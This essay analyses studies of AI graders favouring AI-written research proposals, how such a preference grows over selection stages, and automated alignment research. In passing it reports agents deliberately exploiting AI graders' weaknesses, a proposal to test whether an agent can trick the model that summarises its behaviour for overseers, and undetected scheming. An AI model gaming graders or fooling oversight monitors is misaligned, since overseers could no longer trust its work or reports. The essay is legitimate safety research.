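Four human reviewers, all faculty members or senior postdocs, scored the 32 proposals from 1 to 5 on clarity, choice of methods, planning of resources, and feasibility. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 did the same. None of them knew who had written what. The average scores were:

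| Author of the proposal | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |
| Average of the three AI authors | 3.51 | 4.47 | 4.41 |
| Human | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |

The excess preference follows directly:

**Claude Opus 4.8: (4.47 − 3.59) − (3.51 − 3.52) = 0.89 points**

**ChatGPT Pro 5.5: (4.41 − 3.47) − (3.51 − 3.52) = 0.95 points**

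Each difference is nearly a quarter of the distance between the lowest and highest possible marks. Leniency towards weak work probably explains the result in real conference reviews, but it can't easily explain this one, because human reviewers rated the AI-written and human-written proposals about equally. The AI graders also gave the human-written proposals almost the same marks as people did, and gave higher marks than people only to the AI-written ones.

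Liu and colleagues asked the AI graders to score the proposals and guess their authors in a single pass, so the guess could have influenced the score. When a version of ChatGPT Pro 5.5 scored every proposal before guessing, the gap was still 1.01 points (4.51 to 3.50). A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a gap of 0.52 points (4.24 to 3.72).

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the only AI grader that failed to recognise some of the machine-written proposals. It identified 67% of them, while the others identified the author of every proposal correctly. This fits the idea that recognising a machine author contributes to the preference, but one model is very little evidence. Human reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI-written proposals and 72% of the human-written ones. (The figure of 100% for human reviewers in the paper's abstract doesn't match its results.)

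### No sign of same-family preference

ChatGPT Pro 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both gave their highest marks to ChatGPT's proposals. Claude Opus 4.8 gave Claude's proposals the lowest marks of the three AI authors, so a same-family preference doesn't explain both graders' rankings.

The four scores that these two graders gave to ChatGPT's and Claude's proposals provide a rough estimate of same-family preference. The average was (4.66 + 4.25) / 2 = 4.455 when the grader and the writer came from the same developer, and (4.63 + 4.16) / 2 = 4.395 when they came from different developers. The difference of 0.06 points is far smaller than the excess preference of about 0.9, although eight projects are too few to rule out a modest same-family preference.

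The AI graders also disagreed with people about which AI proposals were best. Human reviewers ranked ChatGPT's proposals last, below the human-written ones. If ChatGPT were the only AI author, the excess preference would be 1.31 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.46 for ChatGPT Pro 5.5 as graders. It would be around 0.7 for Claude's or DeepSeek's proposals alone. ChatGPT's proposals had the most of whatever quality the AI graders valued more than people did.

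### A rubric that suits the AI template

The AI graders may have applied the marking scheme more literally than people did. A top mark requires a logical sequence of steps in coherent phases, a precise list of data, software and computing needs, and a clear treatment of risks. Both AI graders described the AI-written proposals in similar terms, as having a uniform five-phase template, exhaustive lists of tools and a stock step for mitigating risks.

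One example is a project on cosmic inflation, the rapid expansion of the early universe. The human researcher planned five steps over 12 to 16 weeks, starting with a simpler theory and building up to the harder one. ChatGPT's plan lasted 20 months and ended with a step called "Risk mitigation & dissemination", which named a journal and a conference. The human plan had no separate discussion of risks, so a grader who followed the scheme strictly would have had to mark it down. The human panel still rated it above the AI-written versions, while the AI graders preferred the AI-written ones on average.

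If the marking scheme were the whole explanation, the excess preference should be large for structure and resources but small for methods, where the scheme asks mainly whether they suit the scientific goal. The scores for each criterion give these excess preferences:

| Criterion | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| Appropriateness of methods | 0.84 | 1.01 |
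| Resources and tools | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risk | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The excess for methods is large. Human reviewers scored the human researchers' methods 0.26 points above the AI authors', while the AI graders scored them below the AI authors'. The AI graders' preference therefore extends beyond the criteria that the template most obviously satisfies. A tidy layout could still have raised the marks for methods, since graders often let a good overall impression affect every criterion.

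### How far to trust the physics result

On average, the AI graders preferred the AI-written proposals in all eight projects. If each project were a coin toss, this would happen once in 256 attempts. The human panel preferred the AI-written proposals in three projects and the human-written proposal in the other five. A general tilt by the AI graders towards AI-written proposals is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the sample, but the estimate of its size depends on eight human writers and four human reviewers.

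The reviewers also co-wrote the study and often disagreed with one another. They guessed who had written each proposal before scoring it, and nobody tested whether guessing first affected their scores, as it might have affected the AI graders' scores. If they marked down proposals they thought were AI-written, the reference judgement would be too harsh on AI work and the estimate of the AI graders' excess preference would be too high. This would explain all of the excess only if the reviewers had marked AI-written proposals down by about 0.9 points on average.

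Liu and colleagues found that AI graders gave AI-written plans a larger lead over human plans than the human panel did, and that the difference was nearly constant across the projects. This result is more informative about the excess preference than the finding that the lead was largest where the human plan was weakest, with a correlation of −0.95. The lead is the AI plan's score minus the human plan's, so a low human score automatically increases it.

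The experiment also leaves out a large part of what graders do, which is judging whether an idea is worth pursuing. People conceived all eight projects, and the competing proposals differed only in how they planned the work, so graders never had to choose between a person's idea and a model's.

### AI-assisted proposals

The preference seems much smaller when people write proposals with help from AI. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) studied 35 student teams who wrote one-page proposals on machine learning and language processing, some with AI and others without it. Each team submitted a first version and a revision a week later, making 70 proposals in total.

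Human reviewers gave the AI-assisted proposals and the others the same average score, 3.61, across six ratings on a five-point scale. GPT-4.1 gave the AI-assisted proposals 3.90 and the others 3.76. It favoured the AI-assisted proposals by 0.13 points more than the human reviewers did (p = 0.059), about a seventh of the figure for the physics proposals. On overall quality alone, this excess preference was 0.14 points, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.39.

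Even this weak result may be overstated. Only one of the 20 research questions had proposals from both groups, so the difference between the groups may reflect GPT-4.1 scoring proposals on some questions higher than others. The statistical test also treated a team's two versions as separate proposals, although they had the same authors and topic. Chen and colleagues reported the comparison only for GPT-4.1, which had matched human scores most closely, so other models may behave differently.

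Their results also show why a grader's average error is a poor guide to its usefulness. GPT-4.1's scores were typically 0.48 points from the human panel's average, compared with 0.57 for an individual reviewer's. But it chose the same best proposal as the panel for 55% of the questions, while individual reviewers did so for 70%. A funder with money for one project cares most about picking the best proposal. The comparison somewhat favours the human reviewers if the panel's average included their own scores and rankings.

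AI graders may have a much stronger preference for AI writing when they compare literature reviews, which often form part of a proposal. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written reviews first, but an AI judge based on Qwen rated their overall usefulness at 310 on an Elo scale, against 2,490 for reviews by GPT-5.2. On the scale used in chess, a gap that large would mean the judge almost never preferred the human-written review. The judge agreed moderately with experts on whether a review covered the expected papers (a correlation of 0.55), but was much worse at telling sound analysis from plausible mistakes.

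### What TASTE measures

None of these experiments used AI safety proposals. TASTE does, but Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal in its 92 pairs, so it cannot be used to compare how graders treat AI and human authors.

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds four-month safety projects. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted each one. For each of the final 45 questions, the model drafted 80 new proposals, and repeated rounds of filtering, mostly by the model, reduced each set of 80 to three.

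After the ten researchers had scored and discussed these proposals, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident in both scores and had rated the proposals at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer, and limited how often any proposal could appear. To estimate how well a human would do, they sampled scores from other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. These scores agreed with the correct answer 77% of the time.

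Of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written and filtered the proposals, scored 45%. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would often score between 40% and 60%. The results therefore show that these models were worse than researchers at this task, but are weak evidence of which model is best.

The human figure is uncertain too. It ranges from 70% to 82% depending on the rule used to limit repeated proposals. Baig and colleagues also used a more conventional measure, which requires another researcher to have scored both proposals. Agreement on that measure was 83%, but only 50 pairs qualified. Without the four most common proposals, researchers scored about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 correct answers, so a model with good judgement could lose marks by disagreeing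 with that person's tastes.

### Where the graders went wrong

Some models judged the same proposals differently when they appeared in a different order. Reversing the order shifted Qwen3.7-Max's stated probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points, but Fable 5's by only 4.

The models also paid too much attention to whether a proposal answered the question behind it. Graders were instructed to assume that every proposal did this well enough. But when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the questions were different. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points, although only 18 pairs shared a question.

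This resembles the possible explanation for the physics result. In both cases, a grader may be rewarding a proposal for following the written request, when an experienced researcher would set the request aside and judge the science. AI-written proposals could have an advantage here because models are trained to follow instructions closely. TASTE can't test this, since both proposals in every pair come from the same model.

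Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel, and compared the answers with the models' and researchers' preferences. The models tended to prefer the proposals they rated as more important (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but these ratings barely predicted researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Researchers tended to prefer the proposals that models rated as more novel (0.36 to 0.51), while the models' own preferences were only weakly correlated with their novelty ratings (−0.22 to 0.12). The models could apparently detect a quality that researchers valued, but gave it little weight.

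A grader that undervalues novelty disadvantages whoever has the more novel ideas. This could hurt human authors, but it could also help them, since expert reviewers in at least one large study rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones.

Poor judgement and a pro-AI preference are separate faults. A grader that chose at random would score 50% on TASTE without favouring AI or human authors. Another grader could agree with researchers about every pair of AI-written proposals and still score each proposal a point too high when comparing it with human work. A high TASTE score would therefore be evidence of good judgement, but not of fairness to human authors.

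### Human and AI safety proposals

In an appendix, Baig and colleagues report some human judgements comparing human-written safety proposals with AI-written ones. They paraphrased the human proposals and tried to give both sides a similar style. Each side won about half the time. Proposals from their elaborate generation process also won about half the time against proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote without it.

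The proposals may not have been equally good despite these ties, because the researchers agreed with one another only about half the time. Their choices would have split evenly whether or not one side was clearly better. They hadn't discussed the proposals or reported their confidence, the two steps that improved agreement in the main experiment. Baig and colleagues concluded that reviewers would have needed more time and a discussion stage. They reported no AI grader's verdicts on these pairs, so nobody has measured whether AI graders favour AI-written safety proposals more than human researchers do.

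The team tested such proposals against human ones in a small blind trial. In December 2025, it generated 40 proposals on AI control, the study of how to keep AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm. It chose two, made minor style edits, and entered them in the first round of selection for the Fellows Program. The other entries came from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and the selectors did not know that a model had written any of the entries.

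One of the two AI-written proposals aimed to find ways to structure a model's written reasoning so that it reflects how the model reaches its answers, and it ranked last. The other aimed to test whether an AI agent can trick the model that summarises the agent's behaviour for human overseers, and it ranked 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that either was AI-written.

Two AI-written proposals are too few to compare AI and human authors, especially since people had picked them from a batch of 40. But the same design could be used to measure whether AI graders favour AI-written proposals. If AI graders ranked the same 74 proposals and placed the two AI-written ones much higher than the human selectors did, that would suggest a stronger preference for AI-written work than the selectors had. Including more AI-written proposals would make it possible to estimate the size of the difference.

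The marking scale from TASTE is unsuitable for such a test. It defines a score of 1 as a typical idea from a language model, and a 2 as surprisingly good for a model but weak for a human. The researchers knew that the proposals in TASTE were AI-written, so these descriptions did no obvious harm there. With a mixture of human and AI work, the scale would encourage reviewers to give low marks to anything that sounded like a model. An AI grader would then seem to favour AI-written work even if its own marks were fair.

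### Grading conceptual arguments

Many safety proposals depend on questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether a future AI system would have reason to deceive its developers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call such questions conceptual in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. Nobody has access to the right answers or an agreed method for finding them, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments.

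The LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset contains short texts defending a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. The ratings don't measure whether the position is true. The topics include AI safety, ethics and decision theory. Experts rate from 0 to 1 how central the disputed claim is to the position, how strongly the critique refutes that claim, and how correct and clear the critique is. They also note irrelevant material and whether the critique sticks to a single issue, then give an overall rating.

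One of the positions is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated it between 0 and 0.05, because the premise is only about what someone believes. A better critique was that the moral claim enters through the second premise, which implies that her moral beliefs are true. The experts rated that one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 and praised its clarity and precision.

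By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. It makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues use to compare models (*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026). Another 20% comes from a test of whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent with one another, and the last 20% from multiple-choice questions on decision theory.

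According to the research group Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. Experts disagree enough that even an ideal grader would probably score only about 85. The other two tests have a ceiling of about 100, so the highest realistic score on the index is roughly 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 had the best score in August 2026, at 73.6. It scored 51% on TASTE, no better than guessing. Judging a critique of a stated position may be a different skill from predicting which project is worth doing, or TASTE may be too small and noisy to reveal the skill they share.

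### An untried test of preference

LMCA contains both human-written and model-written critiques, so it could be used to check whether AI graders favour the model-written ones. Models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version. No published analysis appears to compare AI graders' errors on the two groups.

The calculation would be simple. For each critique, subtract the experts' overall rating from the AI grader's rating to get the grader's error. Then

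**excess preference = average error on model-written critiques − average error on human-written critiques**

This rearranges the formula given at the start. If a grader overrated model-written critiques by 0.20 and human-written ones by 0.05, its excess preference would be 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The LMCA score can't measure this preference, because one correlation over all the critiques doesn't show whether the grader's errors depend on who wrote the critique.

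Cooper and colleagues report that the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, so a grader that is merely lenient towards weak critiques would appear to favour models. To avoid this, an analyst could compare critiques of the same position that experts rated similarly, although many positions have only one critique or only bad ones.

Another problem is how the team chose some of the critiques. They had models write a large number, then added to the dataset ones on which the best AI judges disagreed and some that those judges had rated highly, including by mistake. This was a sensible way to find difficult cases, but it filled the model-written group with critiques that an AI grader had already overrated. An analyst would need to leave these out, or the dataset would exaggerate AI graders' preference for model-written critiques.

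The experts couldn't see who had written each critique, but say it was often obvious. They also found that a model sometimes made a correct point, seemingly by accident, and then showed that it didn't understand the point. Raters disagreed about how much credit to give in these cases. A strict expert might count the later confusion against the model, and an AI grader that gave full credit for the correct point would then seem biased in the model's favour.

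*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, compared how closely an AI grader agreed with human graders on human-written and model-written answers to legal problems. For whether an answer reached the correct result, the AI's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with human marks on human-written answers and 0.62 on model-written ones. The gap was similar or larger for some other criteria, such as identifying the legal issues.

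The AI grader was therefore less reliable on model-written answers, but this doesn't mean that it preferred them. A grader could give every model-written answer an extra point without changing the correlation within that group. To detect this, LMCA's users would need to report the average error for each group as well as the correlation.

### Ideas before and after execution

So far, human opinion has served as the reference judgement, but research on how ideas turn out in practice suggests that human opinion can favour AI-written work too.

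In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had more than 100 natural language processing researchers write research ideas and review them blind alongside ideas from a language model. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ideas but slightly less feasible. If the study had ended with these ratings, an AI grader that preferred the model's ideas as strongly as the reviewers did would have had an excess preference of zero.

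Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested the ideas in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. Forty-three researchers were each randomly assigned a human or AI idea and spent over 100 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. Other experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

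Suppose that a human panel rates AI ideas 0.5 points above human ones as proposals, but 0.3 points below after people have carried out both. If an AI grader also rates the AI proposals 0.5 points higher, its excess preference is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 relative to the panel's initial ratings and 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8 relative to its later ones. The first comparison doesn't reveal the grader's mistake because the panel initially made the same one.

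The human panel in the physics study may have made the same mistake. If some of the AI-written plans would have failed for reasons not visible in a one-page description, the panel was too generous in rating them equal to the human plans, and the AI graders' true excess was more than 0.9 points. Human reviewers did give the AI plans their lowest marks for feasibility, partly because of unrealistic timelines. But the underlying ideas in the physics study were all human, so the results of Si, Hashimoto and Yang may not carry over.

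Executed projects are a better reference than first impressions, but they are expensive, and judging them still depends on reviewers' opinions of the finished papers. An idea can also fail because the person executing it lacked the right skills. Random assignment prevents this from systematically favouring one side, but with 43 projects, chance could still affect the results substantially.

Researchers could give AI graders the original ideas from this study and compare their marks with the scores before and after execution. Because a recent model may have been trained on the results, they would have to use either new ideas or models trained before the results became public.

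Even a completed alignment research project may not show whether the proposal was good. The proposal about tricking a summarising model could produce a clear result within four months on whether the attacks work on current systems. Its value for safety would depend largely on whether the attacks also work on more capable systems that don't exist yet.

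## How a small preference grows over successive selections

An AI grader's verdict on a proposal is rarely the last one. If the project goes ahead, other evaluators judge whether its results are sound and how much they matter. A preference that is hard to notice at any one stage can therefore have a large effect on what reaches the people making a safety decision, although later stages can correct it.

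### Where authorship enters a research pipeline

Consider a laboratory where people and AI agents both propose safety projects. AI graders choose among the proposals, agents run the chosen projects, and AI reviewers summarise the findings for a decision on whether to release a new model. Authorship can affect the outcome at every stage:

| Stage | What AI systems do | How authorship can matter |
|---|---|---|
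| Ideas | Draft proposals and pick which to submit | An agent may prefer its own ideas to those it finds in human papers |
| Grading | Rank proposals for funding or computing time | A pro-AI preference moves AI proposals up the ranking |
| Experiments | Run projects and drop unpromising ones | An agent may give up on a human idea too early |
| Review | Judge and summarise the findings | AI-written findings may look stronger or get more space |
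| Safety decision | Assemble the evidence | People see only what the earlier stages let through |

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* contains small versions of two of these stages. Each agent ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up only its favourite, so any preference it had would affect the selection before another evaluator saw the candidates. When agents started from a researcher's idea, they had to implement it faithfully before they could drop it, which protected the idea from early rejection.

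Summarising is also a kind of selection. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent pick a small sample of key papers for the overall safety assessment. They point out that people would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter most.

### The arithmetic of a cutoff

Suppose people and AI systems submit equal numbers of proposals of equal quality. The grader's scores for both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, but a pro-AI preference raises every AI score by half a standard deviation. This grader would choose a random AI proposal over a random human one 64% of the time. By the same conversion, the excess that Laurito and colleagues found for GPT-4's abstracts is about 0.7 standard deviations, so a preference of half a standard deviation is plausible.

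The grader accepts everything above a cutoff t, measured in standard deviations above the average human score. If d is the preference and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x, then

**AI share of accepted proposals = [1 − Φ(t − d)] / ([1 − Φ(t − d)] + [1 − Φ(t)])**

To accept the top tenth of all proposals, the grader needs a cutoff of 1.57. About 14.2% of AI proposals and 5.8% of human ones score above it, so the AI share is 14.2 / (14.2 + 5.8) = 71%. For the top hundredth, the cutoff is 2.65 and the AI share is 80%. Other preferences give these shares:

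| Preference (standard deviations) | Top half | Top tenth | Top hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 59% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 71% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 69% | 87% | 95% |

The AI share rises as the cutoff rises because high scores become rare faster among human proposals than among AI proposals. With a preference of half a standard deviation, the ratio of AI to human proposals grows by a factor of 1.65 for each standard deviation increase in score.

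The effect of a preference also depends on how widely the grader spreads its marks. A preference of a tenth of a point hardly matters if the marks have a standard deviation of two points, but it is half a standard deviation if the standard deviation is 0.2. A grader that gives nearly everything the same mark can therefore fill most of the places with AI work even if its preference is tiny in points.

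Xu and colleagues simulated the shortlisting of job applicants, with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each acting as the screener. Résumés written with the screener's own model were over-represented on the shortlists across occupations. This could be self-preference, since the screener and the writer were the same model.

### How the result depends on its assumptions

People and AI systems are unlikely to submit equal numbers of proposals. If nine in ten come from AI systems, a fair grader choosing the top tenth would give 10% of the places to people, while a grader with the half-deviation preference would give them about 4%. Each human proposal's chance of success would also fall from 10% to 4%, whereas with equal numbers it would fall only to 5.8%.

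How much a small preference grows also depends on how scores are distributed. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018), which models a committee choosing finalists from two groups, notes evidence that individual output in many creative professions roughly follows a power law, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If scores followed a power law and the preference multiplied AI scores by a constant, the AI share would be the same at every high cutoff. If the preference instead added a constant to AI scores, the share would fall back towards half at the highest cutoffs.

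A difference in spread can also offset a difference in averages. If AI scores had a standard deviation 20% smaller than human scores, AI proposals would make up 62% of the top tenth but only 53% of the top hundredth, despite the same preference. AI scores might be less spread out if models tend to propose similar things. In the August study, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. But similar methods can receive very different scores, so the spread would need to be measured.

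### When repeated filters add to the preference

Now suppose that the survivors of the first filter, the top tenth, face a second one. The result depends on what the second filter measures:

| Second filter | AI share afterwards |
|---|---|
| Same marks, same cutoff | 71% |
| Same marks, keeps the top tenth of survivors | 80% |
| New marks unrelated to the first, same preference, keeps the top tenth | 86% |
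| New marks unrelated to the first, no preference, keeps the top tenth | 71% |
| Perfect judge of quality, no preference, keeps the top tenth | 50% |

Applying the same cutoff to the same marks a second time changes nothing, and applying a stricter one has the same effect as using it from the start. A second grader with its own errors but the same preference does more harm, because the preference then counts against human proposals twice. A third grader of this kind would raise the AI share to 94%.

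The last row assumes that the first grader measured quality accurately apart from its preference. In that case the best human proposals survive the first filter, and a fair second grader can still find them, but only if it can reject enough of the other survivors. If it had to keep nine-tenths of the survivors, the AI share would still be 68%, even though it would reject only AI proposals. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) makes a similar point about groups whose scores differ in variance. The second stage may be able to correct the selection when the first lets many candidates through, but when both stages accept similar numbers, they work like a single stage.

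To correct the first grader's choices, the second grader must be good at judging quality as well as unbiased. The models tested on TASTE were barely better than chance at this.

Simulations of careers, where small biases can accumulate over many promotions, show the same dependence on conditions. *Insidious Nonetheless* (Du, Nordell and Joseph, 2021) simulated an eight-level company where men and women performed equally well. Gender explained about 2% of the variation in credit for projects, whereas a preference of half a standard deviation would explain 6% of the variation in scores. Men still came to dominate the upper levels. Constant small biases contributed more to this than rare large ones, and the women who reached the top had better records than the men there.

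*Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) reports that smaller simulated companies kept more women in senior posts, partly because employees went through fewer competitions to reach the top. Promotion rounds that took many candidates at once also filtered them less.

*Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* (Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald, 2024) replicated an influential earlier simulation and found that its large disparities took decades of typical promotion cycles to appear. The disparities also required equal variances within the two groups and low, random employee turnover. Bias had less effect when turnover depended more on performance.

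The slow build-up found in careers offers little reassurance about automated research, because AI agents can complete many rounds of selection in days. But the initial preference should matter less if poor results remove weak projects regardless of who proposed them.

### Optimising for the grader

An AI author can also write many drafts and submit the one the grader scores highest. Suppose half the variance in the drafts' scores comes from real differences in quality and half from the grader's errors. Choosing the best of ten raises the expected score by about 1.5 standard deviations, but only half of that gain reflects better work. The other half, about 0.77 standard deviations, is unearned and exceeds the advantage from the original preference.

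A human author who used a grader to choose among drafts would gain the same advantage, so this optimisation widens the gap only if AI authors do more of it. The part of the advantage that comes from grader error would disappear if the final grader's errors were unrelated to those of the grader that chose the draft. That is hard to arrange if models have similar preferences and errors.

*CHASE* (2026) tested longer optimisation by having simulated writers adapt their documents to a fixed AI ranker for 20 rounds. In six subject areas, the features the ranker rewarded became less aligned with independently judged quality, though the effects varied considerably between areas. Control experiments distinguished this change from the effects of arbitrary rewriting. AI agents sometimes deliberately exploit an AI grader's weaknesses.

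The August study includes a small example of selecting for an AI judge's approval. Two additional agents could use a method only if a language model rated it sufficiently novel. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. Since the agents had to satisfy this kind of judge, the higher scores are weak evidence that the methods were more original than the human ideas. In behavioural audits, the method rated more novel did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

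### Displaced human work and flawed machine work

An evaluator that favours AI-authored work can reject good human work or accept AI work that should have failed. Which error it makes depends largely on whether it fills a fixed number of places or applies a fixed standard.

When only the top tenth can succeed, AI proposals take places from human ones. In the example above, 42% of the human proposals that deserved a place lose it. But the AI proposals that replace them are only slightly worse, because both were close to the cutoff. The average quality of the accepted proposals falls from 1.75 to 1.70 standard deviations above the mean. A laboratory that checked only the quality of its funded projects would probably not notice the problem.

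When a review passes every paper that meets a fixed standard, a preference for AI papers does not change how many human papers pass. Suppose that 10% of papers meet the standard. The same preference raises the pass rate for AI papers to 22%, so more than half of the AI papers that pass fall short of the standard. A safety assessment is closer to this case, because its purpose is to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

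Flawed machine work can also pass even when the evaluator has no preference for it. In the August study, automated checks were supposed to reject methods that damaged a model's general abilities. All ten reported methods lowered scores on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They all passed because the samples were too small for the checks to rule out chance.

Replacing human work with equally good AI work still matters if it makes the research less varied. The evidence on how much variety would be lost is mixed. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's other version of the August study, prints the best human and best AI ideas for reducing deception. Both involve training the model to stand by its own honest answers under pressure, so little variety would have been lost without the human idea. Agents given a human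 idea to start from also did about as well as those that chose their own. In the April study, however, Wen and colleagues found that agents made much faster progress when people gave each one a different, loosely defined direction. Without these directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches.

### Misleading research without scheming

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Developers can't safely test a powerful model by letting it cause serious harm, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply. If their judgement is systematically flawed, agents trained on it will learn the flaws. Other sciences correct such errors as new results come in, but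 here the correction might not come until after the developer has deployed a dangerous model.

The assessment can be wrong even if every paper in it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new agent isn't scheming but share an assumption about how agents behave. As an illustration, suppose the odds that the agent is safe start out even and each paper alone would double them. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, which leaves a 0.1% chance of scheming. If they all depend on the same assumption and the other nine add no evidence beyond the first, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the chance of scheming is 33%.

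People make these mistakes too, but the paper's abstract gives four reasons the problem may be worse when AI does the research. Two of them involve an evaluator's preference.

First, optimisation pressure can make a small preference grow. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that reviewers miss. They are writing about human reviewers, but training against AI reviewers that favour machine-like prose would also produce more of that prose, along with any errors it hides.

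Agents that share weights, data and training are likely to make related mistakes, which a similar AI reviewer may miss. A preference for AI-written work makes this worse by removing human work, which is less likely to contain the same mistakes. Human researchers also share biases, so keeping their work helps only to the extent that those biases differ from the agents'.

The other two reasons don't require a preference. Agents may make mistakes people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. They may also produce arguments that people cannot follow. Either way, people may have to rely more on AI evaluators, which would give any preference more influence. The paper's introduction adds a fifth reason, the volume of AI research, which could have the same effect.

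### When outcomes can be measured

One reply is that evaluators needn't judge how promising a piece of research looks if they can measure whether it works. Wen and colleagues gave nine AI agents such a problem in April 2026. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers as guidance. The score was the share of the performance gap that they recovered:

**performance gap recovered = (trained model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (best achievable accuracy − weak model's accuracy)**

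"Best achievable" means the accuracy of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. These scores came from held-out test questions, so no grader's preference for a writing style could have affected them.

The experiment also suggests that filtering ideas by reading them is a poor substitute for testing them. In early trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large set of specific ideas in advance. Many sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents that committed to them made much less progress.

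In August, the agents worked on ten faults with public benchmarks. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed ideas, so a grader that favoured AI proposals on these tasks might have been partly right. But the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations of measurement noise above the average.

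Language models still judged some benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the behavioural audits. These evaluators saw how the trained models behaved, but not who had proposed the training method or how well they had written it up, so a preference for machine-written proposals could not directly affect the result.

Good scores may not carry over to other settings. The best method from April recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics but 0.47 in coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the April study, says that the team deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure and that most alignment problems are not as neat. It predicts that the main bottleneck will shift from proposing ideas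 to evaluating them.

Measurement also protects only the proposals that somebody tests. The August agents could try hundreds of methods because each took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The study warns that harder faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and suggests training a model to forecast which methods will succeed. That model would be an AI grader, and any preference it had would affect which methods were tested.

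### Research that is hard to evaluate

An April 2025 essay by Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people can check them. In "number go up" research, a clear quantitative measure shows whether something has improved, as in the April experiment. In empirical research, people must also interpret experiments and choose new ones, but they can test their interpretations with further observations. Conceptual research, which deals with questions like those in the LMCA dataset, offers neither kind of feedback before people have to rely on it.

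Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating similar work in other sciences. He is most worried about conceptual research, where experts often continue to disagree. He argues that even a safety case built on experiments is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the results into an estimate of risk. Direct measurement therefore answers the concern of Bowkis and colleagues best in the middle of the research process. It helps less with choosing what to measure or deciding what the results imply about a more capable model.

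Authorship can be legitimate evidence at these stages. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A colleague's record and evident good faith give some reason to trust work that is hard to check, but comparable evidence about an AI system may be harder to get. On this view, an evaluator might reasonably demand more from an AI-written argument than from an equally persuasive human one, which is the opposite of a pro-AI preference.

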